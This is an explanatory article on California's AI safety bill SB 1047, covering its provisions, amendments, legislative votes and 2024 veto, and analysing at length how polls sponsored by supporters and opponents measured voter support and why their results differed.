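# Polls, the AI lab employees' letter and the veto of California's SB 1047

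## The bill and its path to the governor

Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest artificial intelligence models. Its author was Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. The bill would have required the developers of those models to write, publish and follow plans for preventing catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Both houses of the Legislature passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

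SB 1047 would have had national reach because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, counted 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies there. Congress had passed nothing comparable, so the bill drew far more attention than a state bill normally does. People still bring up its veto when they argue about whether the public has any say over AI.

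### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), placed most of its duties on the developers of "covered models". Until 2027, these were models whose training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud-computing prices. A new model of that size would therefore not have been covered once computing became cheap enough. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, or trained it further on new data, would have become the developer of a new covered model only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million on them. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency was to reset both computing thresholds every year, while the dollar thresholds would rise only with inflation.

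In practice, the bill would have applied to the frontier labs, the handful of companies that train the most capable models. A startup building a product on another company's model would have counted as a developer under the bill only if it spent at least $10 million on fine-tuning.

SB 1047 was meant to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It also included harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it, as well as other grave harms of comparable severity. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count. The definition did not mention deepfakes, biased hiring software or lost jobs,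 so the bill would have done very little for a voter who wanted the state to act on those.

Under the bill, a developer had to secure a covered model against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol before training began. The protocol, the central part of the bill, had to set out how the developer would test for an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which safeguards it would use and when it would shut the model down. It had to be precise enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed it. The developer then had to follow the protocol, review it every year and publish it, with redactions to protect such things as trade secrets and public safety. The state attorney general could demand the unredacted version.

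Under the bill's shutdown duty, a "full shutdown" meant halting training and stopping only the copies of a model that the developer controlled. If Meta released a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download, it would have had no duty to shut down copies on other people's computers.

The bill also required a developer, before releasing a model, to assess whether it could cause a critical harm and to keep test records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the tests. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not release the model or use it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. The Legislature set no numerical threshold for an unreasonable risk. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how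 it compared with rival developers' protocols, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

From 2026, the bill would have required each developer to have an independent auditor check its compliance every year and to publish a redacted audit report. An executive at the level of chief technology officer or above would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. Theft of a model's weights, a failure of safety controls, or a model acting without a user's request would have counted as an incident if it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

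The bill's whistleblower clauses would have barred developers from silencing or punishing employees who went to the attorney general or the state Labor Commissioner. The employee needed reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the bill's safety rules, or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Employees who reported such a risk were protected even if the company had broken no law and the model fell below the thresholds. Contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks counted as employees. Companies would also have had to run an anonymous internal channel for complaints and send a monthly update to anyone who used it. The clauses would have protected current lab employees who signed a letter supporting the bill that September.

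Almost all enforcement fell to the attorney general, though an employee who suffered retaliation could also go to court. Developers could be fined only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. Fines were capped at 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and at 30 per cent for later violations. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the caps were $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also seek damages, and could ask a court for an injunction, an order to stop, before anyone was hurt.

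The bill would have created a Board of Frontier Models to approve the rules and guidance that the Government Operations Agency wrote on thresholds, audits and risk prevention. The governor would have appointed five of its nine members, subject to Senate confirmation, and legislative leaders the other four. Newsom described the board as overseeing the development of large models, which was broader than its role in the bill. Companies would not have needed a licence or any other permission from the board to train or release a model.

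Two provisions had little to do with the labs' own safety plans. The bill would have required operators of very large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. It also outlined a public cluster called CalCompute, meant to widen access to computing power, but that part would have taken effect only once the Legislature funded it.

### What the August amendments took out

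This was a milder bill than the one that California had argued about all summer. An Assembly committee passed it on 15 August, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047*, after Wiener had accepted a set of changes, several of them in answer to criticism from Anthropic. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* dates the amended versions to 19 and 22 August. The changes removed or cut back:

- the Frontier Model Division, a proposed new state regulator, which left the Board of Frontier Models and an existing agency to do part of its work;
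- criminal liability for perjury if a company lied in its safety certifications;
- the demand for "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause critical harm, which became a duty of reasonable care;
- the attorney general's power to seek civil penalties before any harm or imminent threat;
- coverage of models that a company had fine-tuned for less than $10 million.

Some of the polls asked about an earlier version of the bill, describing a new regulator or criminal penalties that legislators had removed before the final votes.

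### The votes, the veto and the override that never came

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. It cleared a Senate committee by 5 to 0 on 16 May, with Democrats casting all five votes and the two Republicans not voting (Open States, *Vote on SB 1047*, 2024). The full Senate passed it by 32 to 1 on 21 May.

The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August by 48 to 16, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), the official record. Some news reports gave other totals because reporters had taken their numbers while members could still add votes. The margin was comfortable, but the bill was more contested than those immediately before and after it, which each passed by 77 to 0. Seven of the sixteen noes on SB 1047 came from Democrats, and two Republicans voted for it. Of the 77 members who had answered the roll that morning, 13 did not vote on the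 bill. An ordinary bill needs 41 ayes in the Assembly, a majority of all 80 seats, so not voting has the same effect as voting no.

The Assembly had amended the bill, so the Senate had to vote again. It approved the changes on 29 August. The vote was 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Votes against the bill had risen from one in May to nine, even though the bill had become weaker.

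The bill reached the governor's desk on 9 September, the day the lab employees published their letter. The law firm Pillsbury (2024) counted 38 AI bills that the Legislature sent Newsom that season, and he had until 30 September to act on them. He vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September, objecting chiefly that it picked out models by their size and cost.

A California governor vetoes a bill by returning it unsigned, with his objections, to the house where it began. The Legislature can override the veto with the votes of two-thirds of the members of each house, which is 27 of 40 senators and 54 of 80 Assembly members. The California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2024) lists the Senate requirement of 27 beside SB 1047. In the final votes on the bill, it received three more votes than an override would require in the Senate and six fewer in the Assembly.

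Six of the 13 members who didn't vote could have closed that gap. But voting for a bill doesn't commit a legislator to overriding a veto, least of all one by a governor of the same party. Another Senate bill passed 39 to 0 and 78 to 0 in September 2023, according to LegiPlex. Newsom vetoed it the next month, and in January the Senate struck it from its file with the veto sustained. California's Legislature last overrode a veto in 1979, when Jerry Brown was governor, and it held no override vote on SB 1047. In practice a veto in California is final, so the bill's fate depended on Newsom even after both houses had passed it.

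The AI industry was split over the bill. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk, who owns the frontier lab xAI, gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The state's main business lobby, the California Chamber of Commerce, also opposed it, as did eight of California's members of Congress. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed the bill, as did the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

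### Some terms from polling

The evidence on public opinion about the bill comes from polls. A likely voter is a respondent whom the pollster expects to vote in the coming election, usually based on what the person says about voting, official records of past turnout, or both. Pollsters make this judgement differently, so two samples of "likely voters" can contain rather different people.

The margin of error measures how far a poll's result may be off because of chance in who was sampled. For a random sample of n people in which a share p gives some answer, the usual 95 per cent margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With an even split, that is about 3.1 percentage points for 1,000 respondents and about 4.4 for 500. If a pollster drew many such samples, about 95 in 100 would give a result within that margin of the true figure. The formula doesn't account for question wording, so a poll that put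 a slanted question to a million people would have a tiny margin of error and still be misleading.

Many pollsters now use a web panel, a pool of people who have agreed to answer surveys online, often for small rewards. Unless the panel was recruited at random, the formula for the margin of error does not strictly apply, because people who sign up for surveys may differ from people who don't. Pollsters try to correct for this by weighting. If people under 30 are 20 per cent of the electorate but only 10 per cent of the sample, each of their answers counts double. This corrects the age balance but not differences the pollster hasn't measured, such as an unusual interest in technology. Weighting also makes the real margin of error somewhat larger than the formula gives.

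Net support is the percentage in favour of a bill minus the percentage against. If 60 per cent support it, 25 per cent oppose it and the rest are unsure, net support is +35. It is useful for comparing polls with different numbers of undecided people, but it is less precise than either share alone. With 1,000 respondents, its margin of error in this example is over 5 points.

In most polls, a majority of California voters supported SB 1047, and more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a statement backing it. The governor vetoed the bill despite this support.

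## What the polls asked and found

Pollsters asked about SB 1047 in at least nine polls between May and September 2024. Eight found far more support than opposition. One, which the California Chamber of Commerce promoted, found the opposite. The pollsters described the bill in very different ways, and most of the organisations behind the polls were campaigning for or against it.

### Who was behind the polls

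Outside groups in California often sponsor bills, helping to draft them and campaigning for them. The Center for AI Safety was one of SB 1047's sponsors, and its lobbying arm commissioned the earliest poll, as the journalist Garrison Lovely reported in The American Prospect. In David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), 77 per cent of likely voters supported the proposal, 55 per cent strongly.

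Another sponsor, Economic Security Project Action, paid for a national poll in September. YouGov (2024) questioned 1,136 voters across the country, few of whom could vote in California elections. The sponsor's press release, *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), led with the finding that 80 per cent of registered voters wanted Newsom to sign the bill.

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank founded by Daniel Colson that favours regulating AI, published three polls of its own and a fourth that it wrote with a critic of the bill. It says it wants to "both gauge and shape public opinion". AIPI published the July results in *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and backed the bill, publicised them in *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024). In August AIPI published the next set of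 results in *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes*. Later that month it announced that 7 in 10 Californians supported the bill.

Adam Rosenblatt, a partner at the polling firm Bold Decision, ran the poll that found more opposition. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) named no client, but the California Chamber of Commerce, which was leading a coalition against the bill, gave the headline figures to Politico's California newsletter just before the final votes. The Chamber also defended the poll's wording when Lovely asked about it. In a notice to legislators, *Vote "No" on SB 1047* (California Chamber of Commerce, 2024), the coalition called the bill "fundamentally flawed" and said many of its members had signed the voluntary AI commitments that companies made to the White House, so it spoke partly for companies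 that the bill might regulate.

Two polls came from organisations with no obvious stake in the bill. The Latino Community Foundation (2024) polled 902 Latino voters in California about the coming election and AI, with funding from two charitable foundations. Economic Security Project Action reported that 75 per cent of them supported SB 1047. Political scientists at the University of Southern California (USC), Cal Poly Pomona and Cal State Long Beach included a question about the bill in a general election survey and published the answers the day after the veto. USC's *Katie Porter early frontrunner for California governor* (2024) reported that 56.9 per cent of likely voters supported the bill and 14.7 per cent opposed it.

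The USC poll has had much less attention than the others, but it deserves more because it did not come from a group sympathetic to the bill. Writing in The Guardian after the veto, Lovely conceded that all the surveys he cited came from such groups and that opponents had dismissed them as biased for that reason.

| Pollster | Sponsor or promoter | Dates (2024) | Sample | Margin of error | Support / oppose (%) | Net support |
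|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research | Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm (bill sponsor) | 18–22 May | 800 likely voters | ±3.5 | 77 / – | – |
| AI Policy Institute | AIPI (for regulation) | 9 July | 1,000 voters | ±5.2 | 59 / 20 | +39 |
| AI Policy Institute | AIPI | 4–5 August | 1,000 voters | ±4.9 | 65 / 25 | +40 |
| Bold Decision (Rosenblatt) | California Chamber of Commerce (against the bill) | 9–12 August | 1,005 likely voters | ±3.09 | 28 / 46 | −18 |
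| AIPI, in The American Prospect | AIPI | Published late August | California voters | ±4.2 | 70 / – | – |
| BSP Research for the Latino Community Foundation | Two charitable foundations | Published by 18 September | 902 Latino voters | ±3.3 | 75 / – | – |
| YouGov | Economic Security Project Action (bill sponsor) | 11–13 September | 1,136 registered voters, national | ±3.1 | 80 for signing / – | – |
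| AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* | AIPI, with a critic of the bill | 13–14 September | 1,018 likely voters | ±3.5 | 62 / 25 | +37 |
| USC | Cal State Long Beach, with USC | 12–25 September | 1,685 likely voters | ±2.4 | 56.9 / 14.7 | +42 |

### How the pollsters described the bill

Few people have a settled view of a bill on AI safety testing, so most respondents were reacting to the description they were given. David Binder Research told people that companies developing the next generation of the most powerful AI systems would have to test them before release. If the tests showed that a system could cause catastrophic harm, such as a power-grid shutdown or a biological weapon, the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards" or answer to the state attorney general. This description was fair about the bill's purpose but left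 out the costs, and respondents read no argument against the proposal before answering. The firm then gave them more information about the main provisions, and support rose from 77 to 82 per cent.

The national poll used the same text, except that YouGov added an opening remark that the bill could have national impact because so many AI companies are in California. The results were also almost the same, with 78 per cent supporting the bill and 80 per cent wanting Newsom to sign it. In July, AIPI had asked Californians a similar question about signing, after presenting arguments from both sides and with a "not sure" option. In that poll, 52 per cent favoured signing and 14 per cent favoured a veto. The 80 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to what Newsom's own voters wanted, although they too favoured signing by a wide margin.

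The AI Policy Institute's main July question opened with a sentence on safety tests and liability for catastrophic harm, then gave each side's case. Respondents read that supporters feared AI would help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. They then read that opponents said the bill would create needless red tape, drive companies out of California and hit small and open-source developers hardest, and that its supporters were "fear mongering". The opponents' case came last and was at least as long as the supporters'. However, the opening sentence favored the bill. It tied liability to a failure to take "appropriate precautions", a condition that is hard to object to, and did not mention the new state regulator, which was still part of the bill in July.

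AIPI's polls found 59 per cent support in July, 65 per cent in early August and 70 per cent in late August. Lovely wrote in The Guardian that support had risen over time, and it may have. But between July and early August opposition also rose, from 20 to 25 per cent, so net support went only from +39 to +40. The main change was that fewer people said they were not sure. The six-point rise in support between those two polls could also have been chance, though the eleven-point rise from July to late August probably was not.

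The wording may also explain the high figure among Latino voters. In its July poll, the AI Policy Institute (2024) found 60 per cent support among Latino respondents and 59 per cent among all respondents. The Latino subgroup was small, so its figure is rough, but it does not suggest that Latino Californians were unusually keen on the bill.

Rosenblatt prepared respondents differently. Just before asking about SB 1047, he told them that experts expected AI to bring California, a state of about 39 million people, up to $400 billion in investment and 11 million new jobs within five years. He asked how important it was for California to lead the AI industry, and 80 per cent called it very or somewhat important. He then described the bill as a plan for a new state agency that would decide how companies could develop AI models. Respondents read that "small startup companies" might have to pay tens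 of millions of dollars in fines for not carrying out the orders of "state bureaucrats", and that some people expected businesses to leave the state, taking jobs with them.

Rosenblatt gave no argument in favour of the bill and did not mention safety, testing or catastrophic harm, so a respondent who had never heard of SB 1047 could not have known what it was for. Among respondents, 28 per cent supported the bill, 46 per cent opposed it and 26 per cent were neutral.

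### The dispute over the Chamber's question

Lovely obtained the question's full wording and published it in The American Prospect on 28 August, the day of the Assembly vote. Wiener called it a manipulative push poll question and said it "describes a made-up bill no one is authoring". A Democratic strategist unconnected with the bill told Lovely the question was "really badly biased" and was surprised that it had produced only 46 per cent opposition. Denise Davis, for the Chamber, replied that the question came directly from language in the bill and pointed to the passages on financial penalties.

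Her defence works for the size of the fines. The bill's caps did allow fines in the tens of millions of dollars.

The poll's phrase "small startup companies" doesn't fit the companies the bill covered. Lovely pointed out that the bill's $100 million threshold was higher than any estimate of the training cost of any model then known. A company that can spend that much on one model is not a small startup in the ordinary sense. The Chamber's wording had some basis in early August, when the bill still covered some models fine-tuned for less than $10 million, which a smaller firm might have been able to afford. But the Legislature had removed those models from the bill by the time the Chamber circulated the poll.

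When Rosenblatt's interviews took place, the bill did provide for a new agency, the Frontier Model Division, but its job was to oversee compliance with safety requirements, which is much narrower than deciding how companies could develop AI. Legislators removed the division a few days later, so on the eve of the final votes the Chamber was promoting poll results about a regulator that was no longer in the bill. The fines in the final bill were for breaking duties set out in the law, not for disobeying bureaucrats, and the attorney general would have had to go to court to get them.

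Wiener's term "push poll" is too strong as pollsters use it. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR 2022) uses it for disguised telemarketing, in which callers ring very large numbers of voters to change their minds and have no real interest in the answers. Rosenblatt, by contrast, named his firm, questioned about a thousand people and wrote up the results. The Insights Association's *Push polls* makes the same distinction and adds that serious polls can include "push" questions, even ones containing incorrect information, because campaigns want to know which messages work.

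A push question gives claims or arguments for only one side before asking for an opinion. Rosenblatt's question was a plain example, and Binder's was a milder one. AAPOR judges such surveys by whether they contain false or misleading statements and whether they treat respondents fairly. Binder's description was selective but accurate, while Rosenblatt's line about small startups was misleading.

The Chamber poll still has some use as a test of a message, because it suggests how Californians would have divided if they had heard only a strong version of the opponents' case. Even then, opposition to the bill fell short of a majority.

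### The joint poll

AIPI's critics had also complained about its questions. In September Colson therefore wrote a new set with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, who opposed SB 1047 and was sceptical of AI regulation in general. They agreed on the wording before AIPI put the questions to likely voters through online panels. This is about the best remedy for partisan polling, since each author can reject wording that favours the other's side. AIPI still ran the survey and wrote the press release.

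The new description was drier and less flattering. Respondents read that the bill would require safety protocols, audits and certificates of compliance, create "a new state board to regulate these AI models" and let the attorney general bring civil actions. This time the case against the bill came first, and it used a different argument, that the bill might concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI, which opponents considered essential for competition, innovation and even research into making AI safer. The supporters' earlier points about cyberattacks and biological weapons followed.

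Sixty-two per cent of respondents supported the bill and 25 per cent opposed it. Support was 68 per cent among Democrats, 58 among independents and 53 among Republicans. Overall support was three points lower than in AIPI's poll of early August and opposition was the same, so Ball's help with the wording reduced support very little. Support was eight points lower than the 70 per cent found in late August, and sampling error would account for only about five and a half of those points.

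The rest of the joint poll was less favourable to the bill's supporters. Colson and Ball then gave a longer version of each side's case. The opponents' case now included the arguments that laws should deal with the harms AI was already causing and that long-term risks were a matter for the national government. In this round, 54 per cent agreed more with the supporters and 28 per cent with the opponents.

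Another question listed some of the bill's supporters and opponents. The supporters listed were the majority of the Legislature, the Los Angeles Times, Hinton, Bengio, Musk and a large labour union. The opponents were former US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, San Francisco mayor London Breed, and many academics, startups and investors. Only 48 per cent of respondents sided with the supporters, and 33 per cent sided with the opponents. Among Democrats, 68 per cent of whom had supported the bill in the opening question, 50 per cent sided with the supporters and 32 per cent with the opponents.

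The supporters' lead went from 37 points to 26 and then to 15 as respondents learned more about the other side. The questions differed, and people can support a bill and still find its critics more persuasive on some points, so the drop doesn't measure exactly how many people changed their minds. The poll does suggest that a well-funded public campaign that included prominent Democrats could have cut the majority considerably but would not have turned it into a minority.

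The opening question omitted jobs and companies leaving the state, which was the Chamber's main theme. AIPI had presented that argument alongside the case for the bill in July, and voters still supported the bill by 59 per cent to 20.

### How much of the gap could be chance

Net support was +37 in the joint poll and −18 in the Chamber poll, a gap of 55 points. If s is the share of respondents who support a bill, o the share who oppose it and n the number of respondents, the 95 per cent margin of error on net support is

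1.96 × √((s + o − (s − o)²) / n).

The margin of error is about 5.2 points for the Chamber poll and 5.3 points for the joint poll, or 6.0 if one allows for AIPI's weighting. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so chance could explain a gap of about 7 or 8 points between the polls, but the actual gap was about seven times as large.

Changes in opinion and the Legislature's amendments to the bill during the month between the two polls cannot be the main reason their results differ. AIPI's August survey concerned the same version of the bill as Rosenblatt's and ended on 5 August, four days before Rosenblatt's began. Net support was +40 in AIPI's survey and −18 in Rosenblatt's, and no event in those four days could have moved opinion by 58 points.

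Both firms used online samples of about a thousand people. Rosenblatt counted only likely voters, but so did Colson and Ball, who got a result close to AIPI's earlier ones. The wording and the preamble about jobs are therefore by far the most likely cause of the difference. A pollster could have settled this by giving each version to a random half of one sample, but nobody seems to have done so.

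The published margins of error are a little misleading because they make the Chamber poll (±3.09 points) look much more precise than AIPI's July poll (±5.2), though both had about 1,000 respondents. The usual formula for an even split, 0.98/√n, gives 3.09 points for the 1,005 respondents in Rosenblatt's poll for the Chamber, so his figure doesn't account for weighting.

Working backwards from ±5.2 gives the effective sample size, meaning the size of the simple random sample that would have been equally precise:

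n = (0.98 / 0.052)² ≈ 355.

AIPI's 1,000 interviews therefore gave only as much precision as about 355 equally weighted ones. If each respondent has a weight w, the effective sample size is (Σw)² / Σw², which equals the number of respondents only when all the weights are equal. AIPI weighted its sample by education, gender, race, engagement with surveys and the 2020 election result, and the weights must have varied a lot. For example, the effective sample would be about this small if a fifth of the respondents each counted eleven times as much as each of the others. Those 200 people would then supply nearly three-quarters of the result. The real weights surely followed a less lopsided pattern, but they reduced precision by the same amount.

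This is a weakness in AIPI's July poll, and its later surveys were better. The margin of ±4.9 in early August implies an effective sample of 400, and the joint poll's ±3.5 implies 784 out of 1,018. Rosenblatt, USC and the Latino Community Foundation published margins that match the simple formula, so their true margins were probably somewhat wider. These losses of precision fall far short of explaining the Chamber's result. Even if Rosenblatt's sample had lost as much precision as AIPI's did in July, chance would allow a gap of about 11 points from the joint poll, only a fifth of the actual gap.

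### What the polls have in common

Four polls of California voters, not counting the Chamber's, have figures for both support and opposition. Net support was +39, +40, +37 and +42, differences no larger than chance would produce. The results were surprisingly steady, given that the pollsters described the bill differently and the polls were spread over eleven weeks in which the Legislature rewrote parts of it. Support ranged from 57 to 65 per cent, mostly because some pollsters got more people to take a side than others.

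The USC poll and the joint poll matter most because academics with no stake in the bill ran the first, and an opponent of the bill helped write the questions for the second. Both found a clear majority in favour, so friendly pollsters had not invented that majority. In the summer of 2024, most California voters said they supported the bill when told that it would make developers of advanced AI take safety measures, and most still did after reading arguments against it.

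The size of that majority depends on the question asked. Binder's 77 per cent is best read as support before voters hear opposing arguments. About 60 per cent is a more reasonable estimate for a public debate in which they hear both sides.

### Answers on single provisions

Support for the bill as a whole tells a legislator little about which parts to keep. In July, AI Policy Institute also asked about eight provisions one at a time:

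- safety measures to prevent hazardous capabilities: 74 per cent support;
- cybersecurity, testing, safety protocols and risk management: 73 per cent;
- a means of emergency shutdown: 73 per cent;
- liability for catastrophic harm: 70 per cent;
- testing large models for the capacity to do catastrophic harm: 67 per cent;
- checks by cloud-computing companies on who builds AI models: 59 per cent;
- a public cloud-computing platform: 54 per cent;
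- a new Frontier Model Division: 53 per cent.

Opposition never exceeded 13 per cent, but several of these items included an argument for the measure. It is not easy to say one opposes measures "to prevent hazardous capabilities and risks to public safety", and the item did not mention their possible drawbacks. The ranking of the items is therefore more useful than the levels of support. The least popular item was the new regulator, which Rosenblatt would mention first in his description a month later. Only 36 per cent of Republicans supported it, compared with 66 per cent who supported safety measures.

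AIPI's July press release, *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*, overstated support for mandatory testing by six points. It gave the figure as 73 per cent, but the topline, the pollster's table of overall results, shows 67 per cent for testing and 73 per cent for emergency shutdown. The breakdown by group confirms that somebody copied from the wrong rows, since the release's figures for tech workers are misplaced in the same way. Only 11 per cent of respondents opposed testing, so the error does not change the conclusion, but the correct figure to quote from the July poll is 67 per cent.

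Support for four of the main provisions was 9 or 10 points higher in early August than in July. The AI Policy Institute reported 83 per cent support for safety measures, 83 for cybersecurity, 82 for emergency shutdown and 80 for liability. Few voters were following these subjects, and support for all four rose by nearly the same amount in under four weeks. The rise therefore seems more likely to reflect a difference between the two samples, or in how readily people chose an answer, than a change of opinion.

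In that August poll, AIPI also asked respondents to choose between pairs of alternatives, to test amendments that Anthropic and other critics were then seeking. Respondents preferred, by 69 per cent to 17, that the state enforce safety standards before harm occurred rather than hold companies liable only after a catastrophe. By the same margin, they preferred whistleblower protections that covered contractors and any safety concern to narrower ones. They favoured keeping the Frontier Model Division by 56 per cent to 16. Letting companies black out parts of their published safety protocols was opposed by 51 per cent and supported by 25 per cent. Overall, 55 per cent considered the bill good policy as it stood, and 23 per cent wanted it less strict.

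Within two weeks Wiener had accepted amendments that went against several of these answers. The final bill dropped the division, made it harder to seek penalties before any harm occurred, and allowed redactions, but it kept the broad whistleblower protections. AIPI called its figures an "undeniable public mandate" for the stricter version, which overstates what they show. Probably few respondents had thought about redactions in safety protocols before that day. Their answers probably reflected a general preference for strictness towards AI companies, which is useful to know but doesn't help much in drafting specific clauses.

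### California or Washington

The polls' results differ most on whether the state should act at all. In August, Rosenblatt asked at which level policies for safe and responsible AI were "best addressed", and 51 per cent chose the federal level and 25 per cent the state. He asked this straight after his account of fines, bureaucrats and departing companies. In the joint poll in September, 47 per cent wanted California to take the lead if Congress did not act, while 34 per cent thought that only the federal government should regulate AI, to avoid a confusing patchwork of state laws.

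The two results can be reconciled, because a voter can think that AI rules should be federal and still want California to act if Congress does not. Twenty-five per cent called the state the best level, and 47 per cent wanted California to lead if Congress stayed inactive. If both samples represented the same electorate, at least 22 per cent of voters wanted California to lead in that case without regarding the state as the best level.

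The joint poll's question was more relevant to Newsom's decision because Congress had passed nothing comparable. A preference for federal rules did not by itself show whether voters wanted state rules or none in the meantime. The Chamber's coalition had based its case on the need for a "national approach", and Rosenblatt's question measured the appeal of that idea in general, which about half of likely voters found attractive.

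A third version, in AIPI's July poll, offered a choice between California leading on AI regulation, as a centre of innovation, and avoiding harsh rules that might push companies out. Leading drew 57 per cent and avoiding harsh rules 16 per cent. The choice included no federal option, so the answers show little about how voters would have divided regulation between Sacramento and Washington.

Since the veto, pollsters have asked about the federal government stopping states from regulating AI, and the answers lean the same way as the joint poll. When the US House voted in 2025 for a ten-year ban on state AI laws, a children's advocacy group and the polling firm Echelon Insights found strong opposition to it in both parties, according to Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025). A year later, an advocacy group polled two congressional districts,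 one of them in California, whose representatives had a bill that would block state laws on the development of AI models. Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) reported that wide majorities in both districts opposed weakening protections against catastrophic AI risks. Both groups were campaigning against such bans, so their figures call for the same caution as the polls on SB 1047. Blocking state laws is also more drastic than preferring federal rules, so a voter who told Rosenblatt that Washington was the best place for AI policy could consistently have opposed a federal ban on state laws.

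## How much voters knew and cared about the bill

Support like the 62 per cent in the joint poll could come from people who had wanted such a law for years or from people who had first heard of it a minute earlier. A politician has much more reason to worry about the first group. How much the majority for SB 1047 should have influenced Newsom depends on whether people held their opinion before the interview, whether they would have kept it during a campaign against the bill, and whether it would have affected how they voted.

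### Opinions formed during the interview

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse studied interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Only about 65% of people took the same side from one interview to the next, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Converse concluded that many of them had no opinion and had answered more or less at random. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes.

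Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that vague questions, rather than a lack of real opinions, caused much of this instability. But people do sometimes give opinions on things they cannot know about. In *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), George Bishop and colleagues asked residents of the Cincinnati area about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist. About a third gave an opinion on it, though far fewer did when the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion.

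John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) offers a less dismissive account. In Zaller's model, most people have half-formed and often conflicting thoughts about politics, and they answer a question from whichever thoughts come to mind at that moment. If F favourable thoughts and U unfavourable ones come to mind, the chance of a favourable answer is F / (F + U). The answer is sincere, but it would have been different if the question had brought other thoughts to mind. The model fits SB 1047 well, since net support differed by more than 50 points between a description that mentioned catastrophes and one that mentioned bureaucrats.

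The AI Policy Institute's July 2024 poll contains several signs of opinions formed this way. Even after reading both sides' arguments, 34 per cent of respondents were not sure whether Newsom should sign the bill. Asked how their own legislators should vote, 38 per cent were not sure. Only 22 per cent had been unsure whether they supported the bill, so some people liked the idea but weren't ready to tell an official to act on it. Some opponents hesitated too, as 20 per cent opposed the bill but only 14 per cent wanted a veto.

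The survey's next-to-last question was whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough. The published results have no "not sure" row for this question, and practically everyone picked one of the three answers, with 60 per cent choosing "just right". A third of these people had just said that they didn't know whether the bill should become law. They probably had no view on how strict it was, and "just right" is an easy answer for someone without a view.

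In its published questions, AIPI did not ask respondents whether they had heard of SB 1047 before the survey, so the "not sure" answers are only a rough guide to how many had. They probably understate how many had not, because someone who first learned of the bill from the questionnaire could still answer every question.

Uncertainty also varied between groups. In the Future of Life Institute's published breakdown of the July results, 47 per cent of independents were unsure whether Newsom should sign, compared with 27 per cent of Democrats and 33 per cent of Republicans. Among college graduates, 28 per cent were unsure, against 37 per cent of everyone else. Only 21 per cent of people who worked in tech were unsure, though a sample of 1,000 can't have included many of them.

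Support for the bill was higher among people better placed to know about it, which suggests that support wasn't mainly due to ignorance. Graduates wanted Newsom to sign by 59 per cent to 13, non-graduates by 48 to 15, and tech workers by 64 to 15. Education and party are somewhat linked, so these figures don't prove that learning about the bill made people like it. But they are evidence against the idea that unsure voters would have opposed the bill if they had known more about it.

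Random answers cannot easily produce a large majority. Suppose that only 40 per cent of respondents in the joint poll had a real opinion, and that the rest split evenly or said they were unsure. The rest would have added nothing to net support, so an overall figure of +37 would have required net support of 37 / 0.4, or about +93, among those with real opinions, which is nearly unanimous. Either many more people had opinions, or the people without them leaned the same way when asked. The second explanation is more plausible, and it suggests that respondents already had some general leaning even if they had never heard of the bill.

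### Whether support would have survived a campaign

Ballot measures offer a test of this, because voters first tell pollsters what they think of a policy and then, after a campaign, vote on it. Nate Cohn compared the two for gun control in the New York Times in 2022. Polls had regularly found that more than 80 per cent of Americans favoured background checks on private gun sales. When states put versions of this policy on the ballot, the measures won 59 per cent of the vote in Washington in 2014 and just over 50 per cent in Nevada in 2016. Maine's measure lost in 2016 with 48 per cent.

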